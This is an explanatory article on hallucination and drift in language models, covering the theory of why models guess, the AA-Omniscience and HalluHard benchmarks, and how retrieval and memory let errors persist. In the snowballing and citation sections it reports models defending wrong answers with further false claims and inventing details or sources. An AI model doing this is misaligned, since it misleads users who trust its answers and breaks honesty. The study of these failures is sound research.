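# Hallucination and drift in language models working without external grounding or human correction

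## What hallucination, grounding, correction and drift mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one, and so do agents, which are programs that let a model act over many steps, for instance by searching the web or running code. These models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. If a person checks every answer, a hallucination may waste only the time it takes to catch it. The problem grows when nobody checks and the model's own text becomes part of its next input. A false statement can then persist, lead to more false statements, or cause drift, a gradual movement of the work away from the facts.

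### How a model produces text

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the end and repeats the process. The text available to it at each step is called its context. A model on its own cannot look anything up. What it has retained about the world is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training until the model's predictions closely match a very large body of writing.

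A model that closely matches human writing is fluent, but it is accurate only where the truth follows a pattern it can learn, as spelling does, more or less. Birthdays follow no such pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

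The paper also has a proof that such errors would arise even from training text with no mistakes in it. The idea is to turn the model into a judge. Take an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The model's rate of generating errors then obeys

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

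where |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated. Both subtractions are small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So where the training text gives no way to tell right from wrong, a model that has learned the text well will still produce errors. For arbitrary facts of this kind there is a handy rule: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

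Hallucination is still avoidable. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be useless. Answering "I don't know" instead of guessing is called abstention, and Kalai and colleagues argue that models do so little of it because of how developers test them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only help the score.

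### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false, or that nothing available to the model supports. The second sense is older. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on summarization then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. As models began answering general questions without a source document, the word came to mean mostly factual error. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the newer sense, defining hallucination as a model confidently generating an answer that isn't true.

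It is still useful to distinguish contradicting a source from going beyond it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Researchers call a summary claiming that the regulator rejected the vaccine an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the article. A summary claiming that China had started testing a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic hallucination, because the article neither supports nor refutes it. The claim about China might be true, but a reader can't tell from the article alone.

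The right standard depends on the task. If a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, the answer is true but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues use this case to argue that anyone measuring hallucination should state what counts as the truth, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources disagree. They also separate hallucination from bad planning, though the two are easy to confuse on long runs. An agent hallucinates if it reports clicking a "Submit" button on a page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", but it makes a planning mistake if it reads the page correctly and then clicks the wrong button.

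Published hallucination rates are hard to compare partly because researchers disagree about whether to count errors that a model expresses with doubt. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would reserve the word "hallucination" for errors a model states confidently. Only 35% of the 91 papers they audited defined it that way. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work. A wrong answer like "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912" may therefore count towards one paper's hallucination rate but not another's.

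Some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) gives the usual reasons: the word doesn't suggest that a model perceives anything, it is gentler on people who live with mental illness, and it implies no malice. But it also has conflicting technical meanings. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist however the question is reworded, whereas *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for arbitrary answers that change from one try to the next. In ordinary use, "confabulation" and "hallucination" mean the same thing.

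### Grounding and correction

Grounding means tying what a model says to evidence outside it, such as documents, the results of a tool, or the actual state of a game or a shop. The most common method is retrieval, in which software fetches documents or stored records and places them in the context before the model answers. This gives the model more information, but its answer may still not follow the evidence. In one example that Liu and colleagues constructed, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, retrieval supplies a page explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country with no real capital, and the model names a capital anyway. Retrieval also helps less when a question requires working out the answer rather than looking it up.

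Correction is a signal from outside the model, usually from a person, that a particular statement is wrong. A document that conflicts with an earlier answer is grounding rather than correction, and the model may not detect the conflict. Reminding a model of its task isn't correction either, because the reminder doesn't identify a particular statement as wrong. A model rereading its own answer isn't being corrected, because it receives no outside signal.

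### Errors that pass, errors that last and errors that breed

A model that gets a question wrong may get it right when asked again or in different words. Kim and colleagues tested for this by rewording the question without adding hints, varying the instructions and the randomness, and checking whether any version got a correct answer. About ten rewordings were enough for fairly stable results. If no version works, the model probably lacks the fact or can't retrieve it, and the error will keep coming back until somebody supplies the information.

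An error can also last because an agent saved it. If an agent makes a one-off mistake and records it in a file of notes, the mistake will still be there the next day, even if the model would answer correctly when asked again without the notes.

Errors that lead to further errors are a separate problem. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 would give a wrong answer and then defend it with more false claims. In a separate check, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. This suggests that the models often made these claims because they were continuing a text that already contained an error, rather than because they lacked knowledge.

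In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked for a running total as words arrived one per turn. They then replaced some of the earlier totals in the history with wrong ones. They marked a turn as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. Larger models handled long histories better, but not the inserted errors. The wrong totals did not reduce the accuracy of Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where the model writes out its working before answering, even when every total in the history was wrong.

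That result may not carry over to every task. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, with thinking switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wrong answers in the context cut performance by 38% on spatial mathematics problems and 40% on coding, whether the errors appeared as a user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. In a separate test on three much smaller models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, performance dropped by another 14% or more as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. One likely reason for the contrast with the running-total task is that each turn of that task brought a new sum, whereas here the context held a wrong answer to the same question, which the model could copy.

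Drift is a cumulative departure from the facts, the source text, the task or the original manner. Errors that lead to more errors can cause it, but so can a series of small losses that don't look like mistakes individually. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that keeps rewriting its notes on a user. "I like mild spicy food" becomes "likes spicy food", then "loves very spicy food", and the assistant eventually suggests ghost pepper wings. Drift in manner is easier to miss because every statement may still be true. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured it in long coding sessions, one of them 9,643 steps long, and found that some models changed almost immediately, others changed after tens of steps, and one barely changed.

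### How output comes back as input

A model's replies affect its later replies most directly through the conversation itself, because each reply stays in the context for the next one. *Agent Drift* (2026) suggests that even habits spread this way, with one needlessly long reply making the next more likely to be long. Starting a new session is an easy remedy because it clears the context.

A model's output can also go to another model. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, describe agents passing on false information as if it were reliable. The receiving agent often gets the claim without its source, so the error may persist in another conversation after the original one ends.

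A memory store is text that a system keeps outside the model between sessions and feeds back later. Errors in the store therefore persist from one session to the next. Lam and colleagues contrast this with retrieval from a fixed library, where a mistake affects a single lookup. Many agents also consolidate their stores as they work, condensing past records into a shorter summary or a general lesson. The wording can shift each time they do this. If the system keeps a raw log, the unedited record of what was said, done and observed, it can check the summary against that log.

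The slowest route is through training data, when developers train a model on text that a model wrote. The error then enters the weights, and deleting a file won't remove it. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) studied models that learned addition from their own answers over repeated rounds. On problems where the model's own answer was wrong, accuracy fell over the rounds, so the models were memorising their mistakes. But their general skill at addition survived injected errors up to a threshold, and tolerated more of them in later rounds.

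### A simple model of accumulation

A little arithmetic shows why correction matters so much once output returns as input. What follows is an illustration with made-up rates, and nobody has fitted it to data. Imagine a store of statements, all true at the start. At each step a share p of the true ones turns false, and somebody corrects a share c of the false ones. If e(t) is the false share after t steps, then

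e(t+1) = e(t) + p(1 − e(t)) − c·e(t)

The false share stops changing at p/(p + c), where new errors balance corrections. With an error rate p of 1% and no correction, about 63% of the statements are false after 100 steps, and the share keeps rising towards 100%. Lowering p to 0.1% only delays this, and the share reaches 63% after 1,000 steps. With p at 1% and a correction rate c of 10%, the false share levels off near 9% and gets halfway there in about six steps. Halving the error rate lowers that final level by the same amount as doubling the correction rate.

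Sinha and colleagues assume a stricter version, in which a single error fails the whole task and errors are never corrected. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of having made no errors falls to one half after about 69 steps.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) report the closest published parallel to the levelling-off in *Drift No More?*. They measured how far a model's word probabilities departed from those of GPT-4.1 at each turn of a conversation, then fitted a straight line relating the change in that gap to its current size, which is the same form as the p and c equation. In their experiments the gap settled instead of growing without limit, and reminders of the goal lowered its estimated resting level from 20.4 to 17.6 for the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the conversations were short (eight turns in one of the two tasks) and a model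 can differ from GPT-4.1 without being wrong.

Lam and colleagues argue, from theory alone, that periodically checking a system's memory against a raw log can keep drift within a limit set by the time between checks, however long the run lasts. In the illustration, restoring the store every ten steps would keep the false share below 10% even with c at zero. This assumes the log is correct, but a raw log also preserves the model's hallucinations.

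The equation treats errors as independent, but the experiments above show that one error can cause another. Suppose the error rate rises linearly with the false share, from 1% in a clean store to 2% when a tenth of the store is false. With c still at 10%, the resting level is then about 27% instead of 9%. The equation also ignores severity, counting a misspelt street name and a wrong drug dose as one false statement each. It also can't represent a statement like "likes spicy food", which is partly true and becoming false.

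## Questions answered from the model's own knowledge: AA-Omniscience

The simplest case of a model working without grounding is answering a hard factual question with no search tool or documents. AA-Omniscience, a set of test questions from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models answer such questions wrongly and how often they abstain instead. Drift can't occur in this test because each question starts from an empty context, so a wrong answer never becomes input to the next question.

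### How the test works

The original version of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. An agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the bad ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has too many right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about the last-modified date of the Python 3.13 documentation because the answer depends on remembering a particular web page rather than knowing Python. The team also tested the questions on models from several developers to make sure the final set was difficult.

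Each model receives a question with instructions to give only the answer, and to say if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model grades the reply. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader marks "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model says it can't be certain without checking, the grader marks the question as not attempted. In one of the grader's stricter worked examples, "1.5" is incorrect because the reference answer is version "1.5.0" of a software library, so a few of the answers that the benchmark counts as hallucinations are ones most readers would call incomplete.

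If c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains on a questions, the two main measures are

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

A net score of zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions the model failed to get right.

Both measures have limits. GPT-5 wrote the questions, so their wording may suit models from the same family, and most of the sources come from English-speaking countries. A model that refused every question would have a net score of zero, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. The highest refusal rate among those models was 58%.

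### From November 2025 to December 2026

Only three models had a net score above zero when the benchmark launched in November 2025. The table shows four models from that time. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and the other published figures come from Jackson and colleagues. The shares of wrong and missing answers are calculated from those rounded figures, as are all the net scores except Claude 4.1 Opus's.

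| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku correctly answered fewer than half as many AA-Omniscience questions as GPT-5 but had a better net score because it abstained much more often.

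The current version, 1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, added new ones and fixed others, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard at its "Max" setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

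Fable's hallucination rate can be derived from its other two figures. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it answered 79 − 67 = 12% incorrectly. Those wrong answers make up about 57% of the 21% of questions it didn't get right (12/21). Because the inputs are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Of the questions to which Fable gave a plainly right or wrong answer, it got about 13% wrong, so the 57% is not the share of its answers that are false.

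The two versions of the test aren't directly comparable, but most models score lower on the new one, so the rise in the top net score from 4.8 to 67 probably understates the improvement. Most of that improvement seems to come from greater knowledge. The leading model answers far more questions correctly than the 2025 leader did, but it abstains on no larger a share of the rest.

### Why the most accurate model may not abstain best

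Part of the explanation is how the hallucination rate is calculated. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 38, its rate is 24%, because it gave wrong answers to 12 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 29 of the questions it used to abstain on, it has 79 right, 12 wrong and 9 abstentions. Its rate rises to 57% (12/21), even though it makes no more false statements than before. A high rate in a very knowledgeable model is therefore weaker evidence of reckless guessing than it seems.

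This doesn't explain the whole gap between Fable and Carbon. Carbon does give fewer wrong answers. Its 4% hallucination rate means that it answers at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy, compared with 12% for Fable. But Carbon also gets fewer questions right. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to Fable at different settings, and Carbon would have beaten 64 if its accuracy were much above 66%.

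Knowing when to abstain is a different skill from knowing facts, and it may be easier for a model that knows very little. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori, where a small model with no Māori can simply abstain, while a model with some Māori has to determine whether its knowledge is good enough to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by today's standards, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the current board, at 8%.

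### Why a freshly trained model makes errors

The theory of where these errors come from has changed little since the 2025 preprint. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is the revised version, published in *Nature*. Its central inequality relates a model's error rate to its mistakes in judging which statements are valid.

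The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Half of the judge's test consists of errors, all equally likely, so each error appears with probability 1/(2|E|). If the judge accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as often as it appears in the test, which explains the factor of 2 in the inequality.

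The judge can also reject true statements. Suppose 30% of real text consists of true statements that the model rates below the threshold. A calibrated model, in the sense the proof needs, also puts about 30% of its own probability on statements below the threshold. Few of those statements are true, and each true one gets a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of the 30% goes to errors. True statements are only half of the judge's test, so its mistakes of this kind make up 15% of the test, and doubling that gives the 30% again.

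The bound is nearly tight for a birthday the model has never seen. With no information about the date, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half its test. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 363/364, and the actual rate is 364/365.

Training pushes a model towards this kind of calibration. If the model put too much probability on the statements above the threshold, scaling down all of their probabilities would make it fit the training text better, and training adjusts the model to improve that fit.

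The rule about facts that appear only once can seem odd, since a model might well remember a birthday it has read once. Those birthdays matter as a way of estimating how many others the model has never read. The idea goes back to Alan Turing: the share of a sample that turned up exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur once, then roughly a fifth of the birthdays people go on to ask about will be missing from it. In the exact theorem, with s for the share seen once and N for the number of training examples, the bound for birthdays is

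error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with at least 99% probability. With a billion examples the two middle terms together take off only about one percentage point, so a 20% share implies an error rate of about 19% or more in a calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that does almost no worse than this, so the bound can't be raised much.

But it is only a lower bound, and some hallucinations have other causes. Models have often invented book and article references, although authors and publishers repeat real ones all over the web. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. DeepSeek-V3 was not missing a fact, but it receives the word as tokens such as "EEP", which makes counting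 letters awkward.

The proof also covers only the first stage of training. Developers then train models further, partly on human feedback, which reduces hallucination and weakens calibration. AA-Omniscience tests the finished models, so their remaining errors need another explanation.

### A penalty for guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers grade their models. They reviewed ten widely used evaluations, and only WildBench gave any credit for "I don't know". Even there, abstaining might earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

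The researchers also measured how much abstaining lowers a model's accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on most of the rest. When the researchers told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini started guessing and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. So GPT-5-mini had scored lower at first because it abstained, even though it knew at least as much.

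The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model that has probability q of being right can expect

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only if q is greater than t, so answering beats abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. With t at 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. Setting t to 0 removes the penalty and gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading, under which any guess is worth making.

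AA-Omniscience's net score is the version with t = 0.5. A model maximizes this score by answering whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong, but even a model that did this perfectly would still make many errors. Rankings can therefore depend on the penalty. If Fable 5.2 gave the same answers under a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, its score would fall from 67 to about 43. Under a penalty of 9, it would score about −29, which is worse than the 0 it would get by abstaining on every question. Fable might abstain more if it knew the penalty, but the test's instructions don't give one.

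Kalai and colleagues argue that developers should add the scoring rule to the wording of existing tests, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. To see whether this would change which methods look good, they tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed.

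The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, with Gemini 3 Pro's falling from 71% to 61%. A developer using ordinary accuracy grading would therefore have rejected it, even though it reduced hallucination. With a stated penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55 points per question.

In the same experiment, stating a higher penalty made the models abstain more, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by refusing every question. Kalai and colleagues also accept the practical objection that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a model also needs to judge the stakes for itself.

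Some leaderboards have started to take abstention into account. Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate 5% in its overall ranking of models.

### What happens inside a model

Grading can explain why a model learns to guess, but not how it answers some questions and declines others. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) investigated the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. They broke its internal activity down into features, patterns that tend to go with a recognisable concept, and then strengthened or suppressed some of them to see how the output changed.

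They found features that lead the model to say it can't answer, and these are active by default. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress the default. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppresses the default and the model answers basketball. With the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, the default stays on and the model says it doesn't know. When the researchers activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model claimed he played chess.

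Some ordinary hallucinations may come from the same mechanism misfiring. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was probably familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model couldn't recall the title of any of his papers. This would fit the Māori example, since a model that recognises more names has more chances to make this mistake. But the evidence comes from a few prompts on one small model, and larger models may handle abstention differently.

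### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved that any computable model gets some questions wrong, even among questions with computable answers. Kalai and colleagues cite other proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the range of valid output.

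Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had just the first stage of training. They describe a program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it doesn't contradict their theorem because it isn't calibrated. Its output looks nothing like the text a language model learns to imitate. Santosh Vempala, who developed the proof with them, said in a December 2025 talk that later training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

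Much of this disagreement is about whether abstaining counts as a failure. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct output as a hallucination, so a model can't avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know", as it can under the definition used here. Some questions will always be unanswerable, and even a model with a search tool must choose between guessing and abstaining when the search finds nothing.

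The reply is logically sound, but a chatbot limited to a fixed list of answers would not be useful. In practice, the reply works only if a model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong while still answering most of what it knows. In early 2026, the four models that scored worse at the higher penalties than if they had answered nothing could not do this well. Gemini 4 Carbon's result is much more encouraging, although it still gives a false answer to about one in 25 of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

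## Three-turn conversations with and without web search: HalluHard

A model with a search tool can look up facts, so it should need to guess less often than the models in AA-Omniscience. But it has to find the right document, read the right part and report it faithfully. HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026, tests models with and without web search in three-turn conversations. Each answer stays in the context for the next question, so the benchmark also gives some evidence about whether errors carry over.

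### How retrieval works and where it fails

Suppose a user asks whether SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier, includes questions whose answers change over time. A model with web search typically goes through five steps.

The model first writes a search query. A query that names SimpleQA will probably find the paper that introduced it. A vaguer query, such as "questions with changing answers", may return pages about a different test, and then every later step will be based on the wrong document.

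After a search engine returns links, usually with a snippet from each page, software has to fetch the pages themselves. Some sites block automated visitors, and some tools can't open PDFs. If fetching fails, the model has only the snippets. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how relying on snippets can cause errors in SAFE, an older fact-checking program. SAFE may reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

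A full paper may be too long to use whole, so the software splits it into blocks and selects a few. One common method converts the query and each block into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. With q for the query's list and d for a block's, the usual score is

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

and the highest-scoring blocks go forward. The score reflects whether a block is about the same subject, which isn't the same as whether it answers the question. A passage saying that SimpleQA's answers must stay fixed and a passage about a test whose answers change could both score well.

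The software then places the selected blocks in the context, along with the question and the conversation so far. If an earlier answer contained a mistake, the model can now draw on both the mistake and the evidence against it.

Finally, the model writes its answer and cites its sources, and it can make mistakes even with the right document available. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a claim correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but describes the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper says that the answers should not change over time. Models also make up details that their sources lack. *Calling the AI bluff*, a small test from September 2026 by Earn Honest Dollar, a marketplace for AI agents, asked models for details such as a price or an author from web pages that didn't give them. The models invented 70.7% of the missing details, or 20.2% when told not to guess.

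### How HalluHard tests models

The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question concerns a mechanic on trial for assault. A witness will testify that the night before the alleged crime, the mechanic talked about going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away, and the model must decide whether this testimony is admissible. The research questions come from papers published up to 2023, half of which are obscure, with 5 to 30 citations.

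After the tested model answers, a second model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, then another. The second model is told to ask what a practitioner or student might naturally ask next, but it isn't told to check the previous answer, so the tested model gets no planned correction.

In law, research and medicine, the model must cite a source for its factual claims. To save money, the researchers ran 100 conversations in each field and had an automated judge check up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per field for each model. The judge searches the web for the cited source, reads it (including PDFs) and decides whether it exists as cited and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. A true statement with the wrong citation therefore counts against the model, which wouldn't happen in AA-Omniscience.

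Coding answers rarely include citations, so the judge checks the full answer for software packages, functions or options that don't exist, such as a "read_jsonl" function in the Python library pandas. If it finds even one, the whole answer counts as a hallucination.

### What search changed

These are the early-2026 hallucination rates for the two models that the researchers tested both ways.

| Field | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
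|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Opus's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by almost a third. The summary on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* gives about 30% for both models with search, but that figure fits only Opus. Both models date from late 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the results are more useful for showing where errors arise than for estimating how often current models make them. The comparison is also narrow because the judge couldn't open the links that Gemini's search returned, and the services offering the open-weight models had no built-in search.

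The rate was higher with search in two of the eight comparisons, by about 2 points for GPT-5.2 in law and about 3 points for Opus in coding. Neither increase is good evidence that search makes models less accurate. GPT-5.2's legal rate without search was 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, so it can vary by a few points without any clear cause. Most of Opus's increase came from one programming language, Elixir, where its rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0% on about 150 answers. Its rate in R didn't change.

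Larger models hallucinated less than smaller ones from the same family. Without search, the average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for the full GPT-5. Reasoning before answering helped the GPT models but not DeepSeek's. More reasoning can also lead to longer answers with more claims to check. In law, Opus had nearly the same rate at low effort (46.2%) as at high effort (44.8%), but the number of claims collected rose from 1,184 to 1,454, so the number of hallucinated claims rose from roughly 550 to 650.

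### Missing sources and sources that don't support the claim

An invented source is fairly easy to catch because a reader who looks for it finds nothing, but it takes longer to notice that a real paper doesn't contain what the model attributes to it. Fan and colleagues published separate failure rates for the two problems on the research questions, but the rates overlap because most claims with a missing source fail on both counts. Subtracting the missing-source rate from the overall hallucination rate leaves the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

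| Research questions | Source not found as cited | Real source, claim unsupported | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6% | 46% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 23% | 70% |

Search cut the number of missing sources by about four-fifths for both models. With search, Opus also made half as many claims that a real source failed to support, while GPT-5.2 made almost as many as before. But GPT-5.2 cited real sources far more often with search, and the share of those citations that failed to support the claim fell from 66% to about 49%.

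The two models may differ because they used different kinds of sources. Fan and colleagues observed that GPT more often retrieved research papers, while Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. If this explains the difference, GPT-5.2 often cited better sources without having read them.

Training data may explain why models get a paper's title right more often than its contents. The title appears across the web, in reference lists and on other people's pages, but the detailed findings may appear only in the paper itself. Similarly, in the coding questions, models invented functions more often than whole packages.

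A separate experiment in HalluHard used 350 short questions about things that were either obscure or made up, such as the dimensions of a little-known painting or the height of the nonexistent Mount Everbriar. In art and research, where the two kinds could be compared directly, models tended to decline to answer about made-up items and guess about obscure real ones. Lindsey and colleagues' finding about familiar names may explain this, since an obscure painter could be just familiar enough to keep a model from declining. The pattern also suggests a weakness in letting a model decide when to search, because it may not search when a subject seems familiar.

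### From one turn to the next

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates generally rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. To support this, they counted how many wrong references from the first answer to a research question reappeared later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166, or 20%. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or 4%, and the other five models they checked repeated between about 4% and 13%.

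These counts show that some errors persist, but they don't establish that the errors cause the rise. Even GPT-5.2, which repeated the largest share of its wrong references, repeated only about 20% of them. A model might also repeat a wrong reference because its weights make that reference likely, in which case it would make the same mistake in a fresh conversation. The later questions may also be harder, since the simulated user in law is instructed to ask a specific question about precedents, cases or principles.

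To separate these explanations, researchers could replace a model's first answer with a correct one, keep the follow-up question the same, and see whether the next answer improves. Sinha and colleagues did nearly the reverse in their running-total experiment, where planted errors often led to new ones. Their result makes it plausible that earlier errors also lead to later ones in HalluHard, though adding numbers is very different from citing case law.

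In coding, by contrast, hallucination rates fell over the three turns. The conversations tended to begin with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function or handling one unusual input, which gave the model fewer opportunities to invent things. If the later answers were also shorter, that alone would lower the rate, because the judge marks a whole answer as a hallucination for a single invented function. Accuracy therefore does not always fall as a conversation gets longer, even when nobody corrects the model. Three turns are too few to tell whether the rise in the other fields would continue or level off.

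### What the judge can get wrong

HalluHard's judge also relies on retrieval, so it can fail in the same ways as the models it checks. For each claim, it searches up to five times, typically opening two web pages and one PDF each time, and then selects roughly 1,500 words by embedding similarity. If the selected text omits the supporting sentence, the judge may mark a sound claim as unsupported. When the judge can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that can search further.

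To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether a source existed and 87.9% on whether it supported the claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The students agreed with each other only 92.5% of the time, so some claims are hard even for human checkers to settle.

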